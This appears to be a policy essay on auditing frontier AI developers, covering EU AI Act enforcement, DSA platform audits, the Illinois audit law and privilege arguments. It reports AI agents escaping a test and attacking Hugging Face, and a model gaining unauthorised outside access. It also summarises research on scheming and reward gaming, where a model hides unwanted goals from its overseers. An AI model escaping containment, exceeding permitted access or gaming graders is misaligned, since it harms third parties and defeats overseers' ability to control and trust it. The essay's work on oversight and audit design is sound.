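The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 of them and that they came from two OpenAI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

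Some lawyers think the research exclusion puts these tests beyond the Commission's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the act's main architects, read the law similarly and want to change it. They complained that the act does not apply to research, development or testing and so leaves Europeans exposed to dangerous experiments, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

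The Commission disagrees. One of its officials told reporters that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico, which reported the remark in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

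The Commission's reading relies on an activity's consequences, although the exclusion depends on when the activity takes place. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an escape poorly. The Commission could answer that once a model is acting on other people's computers, the developer is no longer only testing it. Its position is much easier to defend if the model was already on sale in Europe, since the exclusion covers only activities before release.

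Even if a court accepts the Commission's reading, officials could examine how a company secured its test environment only after an agent had escaped and done damage, not while engineers were still arguing about whether the environment was secure.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to meet their duties on systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Those that have not must show in another way that they meet these duties.

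Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, which apply when the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe or could not find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The exception for comparable models saves developers from repeating the full evaluation for every small update. The developer compares the new model with one that has already been evaluated, largely on benchmark scores and similarities in design. This comparison could miss a change in something the benchmarks don't measure, such as the model's tendency to evade restrictions during long tasks. The developer makes the comparison itself, but it must explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, why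 the exception applies.

A developer that fails to find an evaluator may still go ahead, but it must count the missing assessment as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on how early it started looking and whether it offered terms that a serious evaluator could accept.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them and test them adversarially, but it does not expressly require outside testing. The explicit requirement is in the Code, and a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, therefore slightly overstated the act's requirements when she described outside testing of these models as an obligation under it.

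### What the evaluators may see

The Code requires "adequate access", which may go much further than what a customer gets. The Future of Life Institute's examples of such access include a model's activations (its internal numerical states as it works), its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next words) and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer). Evaluators may also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If the public version refuses to explain how to culture a virus, an evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could explain it to someone who got around the refusal.

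Evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. But the listed access covers only the model, so evaluators would not necessarily see governance records.

### Decisions to proceed

The Code covers a company's decisions through reports to the AI Office. Signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria they define in their own frameworks. In a Model Report, they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

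This duty directly covers deliberation about safety, which few audit rules do. But the company writes the account, so it could truthfully report that its safety committee had considered the test results and approved the release, and leave out two written objections. An official would have to ask for the committee's records to find them.

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns the people who manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must define and allocate four responsibilities:

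- risk oversight, which belongs with those who supervise the company's management of risk
- risk ownership, for those who manage the risks from particular models
- risk support and monitoring, for those who help the owners and check on them
- risk assurance, for those who tell the company's supervisors whether the whole process works.

Assurance is close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues propose. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An examiner can look for concrete evidence that it has done so. For example, if the head of risk monitoring wanted to run the missing three weeks of tests but could not get the computing time, the company would struggle to show that it had provided adequate resources.

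### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and any other information needed to assess compliance under Article 91 of the act. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, either to assess compliance when that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability.

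The European Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so withholding records from the Commission is much riskier than withholding them from an auditor in Illinois.

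The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The Commission must specify the access it wants, which can include source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can demand every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

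The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging of the Commission's tests. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train the next version to answer those particular questions safely, or prepare its defence before the evaluation ended.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with developers, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but it doesn't choose or pay the expert.

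All these access provisions concern the model. To get minutes and emails, the Commission would have to use its power to request information, and the developer could dispute whether a particular record was necessary to assess compliance. Interviews are even harder to obtain. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises in connection with AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, which include systems that a developer builds on its own model. Officials might therefore be able to question staff about a chatbot but have a weaker legal basis for asking how the model inside it was trained.

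### Confidentiality

The confidentiality rules mainly restrict what the Commission may pass on to others. Its experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must generally protect the business secrets in documents it has obtained, but it can require the company to justify its claim to secrecy for each document or passage.

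The company may also have to supply a redacted version and briefly describe each item it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may assume that nothing in the document is confidential, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also disclose material over the company's objection if an overriding interest justifies it, after issuing a reasoned decision. A developer in Europe therefore has less control over what stays secret than one in Illinois, which can largely decide for itself what to redact from an audit report.

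### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set of questions, for developers of the most advanced models, covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

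OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. By 9 November every company had answered the August requests and the Commission was analysing the replies. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

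Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a severe form of the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe. A regulator can demand all records of an incident under threat of a large fine, but that achieves little if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

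The Commission still depends on developers and foreign governments for access to models. La Gazette France reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency could test Anthropic's Mythos model only after months of negotiation, because the American government had severely restricted its distribution outside the United States. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the meantime, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Virkkunen said that the usual first step is a request for information and that a formal investigation may follow.

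### Mandatory audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor at their own expense at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the act's third chapter, which range from handling reports of illegal content to transparency about advertising. The auditor also checks compliance with any commitments the company has made under the act's codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

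Two of these duties resemble the rules for AI developers. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the systemic risks of its service, such as effects on elections, children and fundamental rights, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. A platform that kept a harmful recommendation algorithm because it increased viewing time would have made both a commercial and a safety decision. The audit provisions do not exempt commercial strategy.

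The platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Auditors have a duty of confidentiality, but the platform can't use that duty to obstruct the audit. These terms are broader than the access to "materials" in Illinois, and closer to those in the FRONTIER Act bill.

The Commission adopted a delegated regulation under the DSA that sets more detailed rules for how audits are done. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence that they haven't missed errors, omissions or misrepresentations. This requires sufficient evidence and suitable methods, according to the text on Lexaris, a legal database. If auditors cannot audit something or reach an opinion on it, their report must explain why.

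The platform sends the audit report to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is established. It must respond to the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report, as IEU Monitoring describes. Before publishing these documents, it may remove confidential information, text that would expose security weaknesses, and anything that could undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still receive the complete reports and the reasons for the removals.

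What remains can be fairly detailed. The audit report that X (2025) published is 86 pages long and has an appendix giving the nature, timing and results of the auditor's tests.

### Results of the platform audits

Almost every audited platform has failed on at least one point. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that only Wikipedia, out of 19 services in the first round in 2024, avoided any negative conclusion. The second round covered 23 services, 21 of which had published their reports by early December 2025. Nineteen of those reports had negative opinions, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Stripchat's was fully positive.

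These totals make the platforms look worse than the individual findings do, because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) compared the share of each kind of finding across the two rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages add up to 100 in both rounds, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditors gave no opinion. KPMG found that the negative results in the first round clustered around procedures for reporting illegal content, gaps in terms and conditions, and transparency reports. An auditor can check many of these duties against a fairly clear rule.

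Auditors were more lenient about systemic risk. Only X received any negative opinions under Articles 34 and 35 in the first round, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a stated remedy, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law's formal requirements. A platform could do well on these checks even if its remedies didn't work.

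The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for their reluctance to interpret the law or meaningfully assess systemic risks, particularly those from recommendation algorithms. It also found that platforms supplied some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. This weakens an audit much as using a developer's own framework as a federal criterion does. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) traces the demand for outside verification to doubts about whether platforms' own data is reliable and complete. Letting platforms write the benchmarks brings back part of that problem.

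Some auditors declined to give an opinion on matters already under Commission investigation. The DSA Observatory counted four such disclaimers on the systemic-risk obligations in the first round of audits, all for platforms the Commission was investigating for possible breaches of those obligations. KPMG reports that Commission investigations still limited the overall conclusions in the second round.

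Auditors have reason for this caution, because the Commission has stronger powers than a private auditor and a platform might use a favourable opinion to defend itself. But the DSA doesn't exempt obligations under investigation from the audit, and an open case doesn't take away the auditor's access to data and staff. X was under investigation when its auditor gave the negative opinions, so evidently not all auditors regarded an open case as a bar.

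The disclaimers leave readers without an audit opinion on duties that the Commission already suspects a platform of breaching, and a Commission case can take years. An auditor worried about prejudging the case could still publish the tests it ran and the facts it found, and leave the legal conclusion to the Commission.

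## The case for exempting some internal decisions

A subject exemption, such as one for commercial strategy, would narrow an audit before it begins, whereas platform auditors narrow their own audits when they decline to judge matters under investigation. Companies have obvious reasons to want such an exemption, but the main opponents of the Illinois audit asked for something else.

CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, asked the governor of Illinois to reject SB 315 and first study whether credible auditors exist (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). Bos, the vice-president of another association, NetChoice, argued against the audit clause in testimony to legislators, saying that companies cannot comply with auditing standards that nobody has written (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). A week later, Bos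 asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit clause. Neither association proposed keeping the audit and exempting some subjects from it.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. According to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Anthropic also asked for changes, as did Senate Republicans and others, and the resulting amendments included protocols for protecting proprietary information.

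The case for exemptions therefore has to draw on general objections to audits, on court rulings, and on laws that protect deliberation in other fields. Some of it is persuasive, especially the part about legal advice.

### Frankness

In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the US Supreme Court decided that the other side in a case should not normally get to see a lawyer's notes of witness interviews. The court reasoned that if opponents could read such notes, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) relied on this passage in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* when he considered what a company can safely show its auditor.

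The same reasoning applies to the two committee members who asked in writing for the full four weeks of pathogen tests. If they expect an auditor to quote them and a journalist to read the report, they might raise the matter by phone instead, or let it go. The committee would then lose a written objection that might have changed the chair's mind, and the auditor would have no record of the disagreement. An auditor with a right to read everything could therefore end up with less to read than one who had agreed to see only the committee's decisions. This argument depends on how much people hold back, which is hard to measure.

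The Illinois act gives them some reason to worry, because a developer can't redact a remark from the published report merely to avoid embarrassment. But lawmakers could address this by limiting what the auditor repeats. For example, the auditor could read both objections and report, without names or quotations, that two committee members had wanted a longer test.

### Protection in medicine and aviation

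The law has protected frank discussion in hospitals for decades. Nearly every American state has a peer-review law that stops people who sue a hospital from obtaining the proceedings of committees in which doctors judge each other's work.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The analysis then counts as "patient safety work product", and with a few exceptions nobody can subpoena it or use it as evidence.

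Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The patient's lawyer can obtain the chart and pharmacy records and question the nurse under oath, but can't obtain the hospital's later analysis of why nobody noticed. Congress excluded medical records and other original records from this protection, so a hospital can't hide a chart by sending a copy to the patient safety organisation. A judge can release the analysis for a criminal case if it contains material evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

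The 2005 act also bars accreditors, the private bodies that inspect hospitals against quality standards, from requiring a hospital to reveal its communications with a patient safety organisation. Congress therefore let hospitals keep some deliberation from outside examiners as well as from people who sue. This is probably the best American precedent for a subject exemption in AI audits.

However, the precedent mainly covers what people say when they review an error. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a review of how its agents escaped from a test environment. Cutting a pathogen test to five days is an operating decision, more like a doctor's order for a dose, which is recorded in the patient's chart.

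Hospital committees that decide whether a surgeon may practise there are a slightly better analogy, because they look ahead, as a release committee does. Some states' peer-review laws cover these committees, but the protection may not extend to the outcome. Illinois courts have protected the deliberations of hospital committees while allowing litigants to learn what action a committee took.

In US aviation, people who report mistakes get some protection from punishment. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use a report to punish whoever filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the same event from radar data or another pilot, it can still investigate and find a violation,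 but it will generally waive the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and a few other conditions hold.

Cockpit voice recordings are a closer model for audits. Crash investigators listen to the whole recording, but federal law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the audio, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. This keeps the crew's unguarded talk off the news without withholding it from investigators. An AI audit law could likewise let auditors read entire message threads but allow only the relevant parts to be published.

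### The self-critical analysis privilege

Companies without a special statute have asked judges for similar protection through the self-critical analysis privilege. Where a court accepts it, the privilege lets an organisation withhold a candid review of its own conduct. It goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington refused to give a patient's estate the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed the patient's care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticising each other if plaintiffs could use their words in a malpractice suit against a colleague.

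Some courts later applied the idea to other reviews, such as employers' studies of their own hiring practices, but many others rejected it. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for confidential tenure reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted records of his employer's safety meetings from before the accident. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the privilege did not protect routine safety reviews. Companies already have strong reasons to conduct these reviews, which prevent accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

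The reasoning in *Dowling* applies rather well to an AI developer's safety committee. The company has to decide whether to release a model, so the committee will meet whether or not its minutes are secret. But if the minutes aren't secret, the committee could write down very little. Requiring the company to record the options it considered, the decision and any dissent would do more to prevent this than an exemption would.

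### Legal advice and work product

Attorney-client privilege is one of two separate rules that protect a company's dealings with its lawyers. It covers confidential communications between them for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that the pathogen test lasted five days, an opponent can't demand the email but can ask the engineer how long the test lasted. A lawyer's presence at a meeting doesn't by itself make the meeting privileged.

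Work-product protection covers material prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. It can cover an accountant's memo as well as a lawyer's. A judge can order a company to hand over ordinary work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The other side can almost never obtain the lawyers' own opinions about the case.

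Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection also differ when the company shows a document to an outsider. As Sentelle explains, attorney-client privilege exists to protect a confidential relationship, so a company that voluntarily shares a privileged communication with someone else gives up, or waives, the privilege. Work-product protection exists to stop one side of a lawsuit from exploiting the other's preparation. Sharing a document with a neutral outsider doesn't necessarily harm that purpose, so the protection survives unless the company discloses the document to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it on to one.

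The *Deloitte* case arose from a tax dispute between the US government and Dow Chemical over two partnerships. The government wanted three documents from Dow's auditor, Deloitte. The first was an internal memo by a Dow accountant and a company lawyer, and the second was a tax opinion from outside lawyers. Dow had given Deloitte both because Deloitte said it would not issue an unqualified opinion on Dow's accounts without them. The third was Deloitte's draft memo about a meeting where Dow's lawyers had discussed possible litigation.

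The court held that Dow had kept its work-product protection for the two documents it gave Deloitte, because Deloitte could not be Dow's adversary in a dispute with the tax authorities and was unlikely to pass the documents on. Accountants' professional rules forbade Deloitte to disclose confidential client information without consent. In an earlier case, though, the court had found a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible" too weak. It sent the case back for a judge to read Deloitte's own memo and decide whether Deloitte should disclose part of it.

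According to Sentelle, most district courts that had considered the question agreed that showing work product to an independent auditor did not waive protection, but at least two had found that it did, in *Diasonics* (1986) and *Medinol* (2002). In 1997, the First Circuit held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost protection for expense reports it had shown to the Defense Department's audit agency, because the department was the most likely opponent in a dispute over expenses.

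In *Textron* (2009), the First Circuit held that spreadsheets estimating a company's chances of losing tax disputes were not work product, because the company had made them to support its accounts. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as Faegre Drinker's *The D.C. Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* (2010) notes. A developer therefore can't count on courts in every part of the country to give the same answer.

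### When an audit statute is silent on privilege

The Illinois General Assembly entitled the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" and did not mention privilege or waiver. Suppose a developer asks its law firm whether a five-day pathogen test would violate its framework, and the auditor later asks for the firm's reply. Attorney-client privilege covers the reply, but work-product protection probably doesn't, since the developer doesn't yet expect a lawsuit.

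The developer could argue that "all materials" can't include privileged ones, because the act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". This is probably correct, since judges are reluctant to read a general word as abolishing such an old privilege. But if the act left the privilege intact, the developer was free to refuse, so handing over a privileged document was voluntary and waives the privilege. The developer has a good argument that it waived nothing if the act overrode the privilege, because the disclosure was then compulsory. It won't know which is true until a court decides, perhaps in a lawsuit where a victim's family wants the same document, so a careful lawyer would advise it to refuse.

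Work product is safer to share with an Illinois auditor, though not as safe as it was for Dow. An AI auditor does not have to be an accountant, so the duty of confidentiality might have to come from a contract. The act's public-records exemption for auditors' working papers suggests that legislators expected some of those papers to reach the attorney general, who enforces the act. The government could therefore argue that the auditor is a conduit to an adversary.

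That argument would be stronger under the FRONTIER Act bill, which would let the US attorney general request the materials behind an IVO's report. Sentelle found no rule that would have required Deloitte to disclose lawyers' work product of this kind. A court could distinguish *Deloitte* fairly easily if the attorney general was entitled to an IVO file containing such work product.

The most convincing argument for limiting an audit is that a company should be able to ask its lawyers whether a plan is legal without creating evidence against itself. Otherwise, it may not ask. But legal privilege already protects the advice, so a separate exemption for "legal matters" would mostly shield material that privilege doesn't cover, such as test logs, business discussions with a lawyer present and the vote on the plan.

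Lawmakers could instead let a developer show the auditor a privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. Congress did this for banks, which can give privileged documents to their federal supervisors and still withhold them from private litigants. If a developer withholds documents from the auditor, it could provide a log of each one's date, author and general subject, much as Dow did in its tax case. The auditor would then at least know that a legal memo on the shortened test existed.

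### Trade secrets and security

A company can't take back a secret once a competitor has it. The chief executive of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that the Illinois bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", according to the law firm Akerman. The risk of a leak is greater if few auditors are qualified, because the same auditor might then work for several rivals. An auditor who had seen one developer's training methods would still know them when advising another on its controls.

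In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on trade-secrets grounds to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and describing training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

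In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data transparency law. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own data or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief supporting California, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

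Even if xAI wins, its argument would only partly apply to audits, because a secret that publication would destroy usually survives being shown to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to include confidentiality duties and on-site review, both of which Illinois allows, in their contracts with auditors well before 2028. It also suggests adapting the rules developers already use when outsiders test their models or handle model weights.

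These measures protect a secret while keeping it in the audit's scope, though they slow the auditor's work. They can also vary with the material. Model weights and unpatched security flaws deserve the strictest handling, since a thief could use them directly. The minutes of a meeting where the developer decided to shorten a test are much less useful to a competitor. If the minutes mention a dangerous biological result, the developer could remove the technical detail from the auditor's copy and let one cleared specialist read the original. The auditor would still see who made each decision and why.

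Confidentiality terms can't rule out leaks, so a developer could reasonably insist that an auditor who has seen its training methods not work for competitors for a year or two. But that condition limits who can do the audit, and is not a reason to exclude a subject from it.

### Freedom of speech

In the United States, companies can also object that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them explain themselves. The Institute for Law & AI warns that laws requiring AI companies to publish information can face this challenge. The leading case for the Institute's purposes is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which Judge Smith (2024) wrote an opinion on a California social media law.

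The law required large platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year. Among other things, they had to say whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about posts in each category. X, formerly Twitter, argued that this forced it to take positions on political controversies.

The Ninth Circuit agreed that X would probably win on those parts of the law. American courts are fairly lenient when the government requires factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech, such as a warning on a product. The panel accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but held that a company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". The state therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to serve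 a compelling interest. The panel thought that California could inform consumers while requiring less of platforms, for instance by having them disclose whether they moderated a category of content without having to define it.

This opinion could help an AI developer. If an auditor asked why a model refuses to repeat claims about election fraud, the answer would reveal the company's view of a political dispute. If the auditor's report then reached the attorney general, officials could press the company to change that view. According to AEI, the Ninth Circuit had also blocked a California requirement in August 2024 that online platforms report on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful content. That requirement looks more like an AI safety framework than the one in *X Corp.* does, because platforms had to assess a risk and describe how they would reduce it.

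The Illinois audit is harder to challenge on free-speech grounds. It concerns mass casualties, very large property damage and loss of control, and there is little political disagreement that these are harmful. Akerman draws this contrast with *X Corp.* and concludes that the disclosures look more like facts about a company's procedures. The federal judge in xAI's case also rejected its free-speech claim at the preliminary stage. The Ninth Circuit expressly left undecided whether California could require platforms to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforced them, if the requirement did not refer to particular kinds of content.

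Illinois's demand for reasons may be the requirement most open to legal challenge. A developer that departed from its framework must publish the auditor's explanation of why, which a lawyer could compare to the "reasons for those policies" in *X Corp.* The comparison is weak because a reason such as "we needed the computing power for another project" isn't an opinion on a contested public issue. Also, the auditor writes the explanation, even though the company must post it on its website.

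If a future law widened audits to cover bias or misinformation, it could sensibly exempt a company's views on which lawful opinions a model should express, while keeping decisions about pathogens, cyberattacks or escapes from testing in scope. Under the current Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, such an exemption would exclude almost nothing from audits.

### Cost and a clear verdict

Opponents of the Illinois bill objected most strongly that auditors would have no agreed standard to apply. CCIA wanted the state to find out what standards auditors would use, and how it would keep them consistent, before requiring any audit. It praised Virginia for ordering a study of these questions. TechNet, a group of technology executives, feared "highly subjective determinations". John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door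 neighbour from acting as an auditor. Curran nevertheless co-sponsored the bill, and Governing quotes him calling it "a bold first step".

Bos also asked how anyone could audit a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk: "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?" Two auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite verdicts. The enacted text does not contain that ban, so this example no longer applies. But the definition of catastrophic risk still includes the phrase "meaningful human oversight", which Bos also criticised.

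Bos also argued that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of research, including safety research. Having auditors read every message about a launch could be expensive and might still reveal little. In a bounded audit, auditors would ask a short list of questions with definite answers and would not assess the company's strategic judgement. Akerman considers Illinois's audit "intentionally modest" in a similar way, because it checks a company's own published commitments and applies only to perhaps a dozen companies.

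Supporters of the act say its timetable answers the complaint about missing standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the 2028 start date leaves enough time to train auditors and develop methods, and that the law itself will create the demand. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, said large international accounting firms were likely to enter the market. These views may be optimistic, as Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

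A shortage of standards is a reason to choose a clearer audit criterion or to start later, but not to leave out a subject. An exemption for "commercial strategy" would give auditors another undefined term, and the company would have to pay lawyers to separate exempt records from non-exempt ones before the audit could begin.

Lawmakers can keep an audit cheap and its verdict clear by limiting the questions the auditor has to answer. For the shortened pathogen test, the auditor could ask how long the test was meant to run, how long it actually ran, who approved the change, what reason they recorded, and whether anyone objected in writing. A competent auditor could answer these from the test plan, the logs and the committee's minutes, without deciding whether five days was long enough.

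## The case against exempting safety decisions by subject

To find out why a company shortened its pathogen test, an auditor has to examine the decision wherever it was made, which might be in a budget meeting. Many audit researchers and evaluators, and some legislators and heads of AI companies, want outsiders to see much more of a developer than its safety team's files. They mostly argue for wide access in general, but their reasons lead fairly directly to a case against exempting decisions by subject.

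### Scope by effect on risk

Under an effect-based test of scope, a decision belongs in the audit if it could change the likelihood or severity of harm from a model, regardless of which department made it or what the meeting was called.

Suppose that in one week a developer's finance team gives the safety team's computing time to another project, a manager moves two biologists to a product team, and the marketing team brings the launch forward. Nobody mentions pathogens, but together these decisions cut a safety test on pathogens from four weeks to five days. Exemptions for budgets, staffing and commercial strategy would remove all three decisions from the audit. An effect-based test would keep them in, but only as far as they affected the safety test. The auditor would need to know that the launch date moved and who knew how this would affect the safety test, but could ignore the product's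 price and advertising.

Brundage and colleagues trace the pressure behind such decisions to a developer's need to build capable models quickly and beat its competitors while also judging when its own models are too dangerous to release. Managers may therefore press safety staff to test less or approve a release early. Brundage had some opportunity to see this himself, since he spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology has similar concerns, and its guidelines for policymakers recommend that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

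Leaving out part of a company can also make an auditor misread the rest. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has good safeguards, while the company's engineers use a more capable model with wider permissions and fewer controls. Or the company might protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Governance records help an auditor avoid such errors by showing who wrote a document and what pressure the writer was under. A test report deserves less trust if its author's manager had already announced the launch date.

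With a subject exemption, the developer would usually choose how to label its records, which would give it some control over the audit's scope. It could do this without lying. For example, if a meeting about commercial strategy changed a launch date, a lawyer could honestly file the minutes under commercial strategy.

Decisions about schedules already affect tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Someone would have to see the launch plan to judge whether OpenAI had a good reason for the schedule, because the test results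 can't show that.

### What a test of the finished model cannot show

A developer may see a warning sign during training, respond to it, and release a model that passes every test. The tests don't show whether the response removed the problem or only made it harder to see. Apollo Research makes this argument in a July 2026 essay, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises. Apollo is particularly worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and disappear before the final version, the only one that everybody tests.

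Apollo has some evidence that behaviour can change a great deal during training. It examined successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, the rate at which the model chose what the automated grader would reward over what the developer wanted rose from 40% in an early version to 87% in a late one. The increase supports testing more than one version, but it doesn't show that the problem disappears by the end of training. Apollo wants outsiders to investigate whether safety training would then have removed the tendency or hidden it.

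It proposes three kinds of access. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the training data and the model's behaviour during training, or review how the developer responded to what it saw. For the third kind, a process review, the developer would document every important change to the training run and what prompted it. For example, engineers might find a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. One such correction may be sensible, but after many of them the model may have learned mainly to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and an outsider could detect this only by seeing the whole series.

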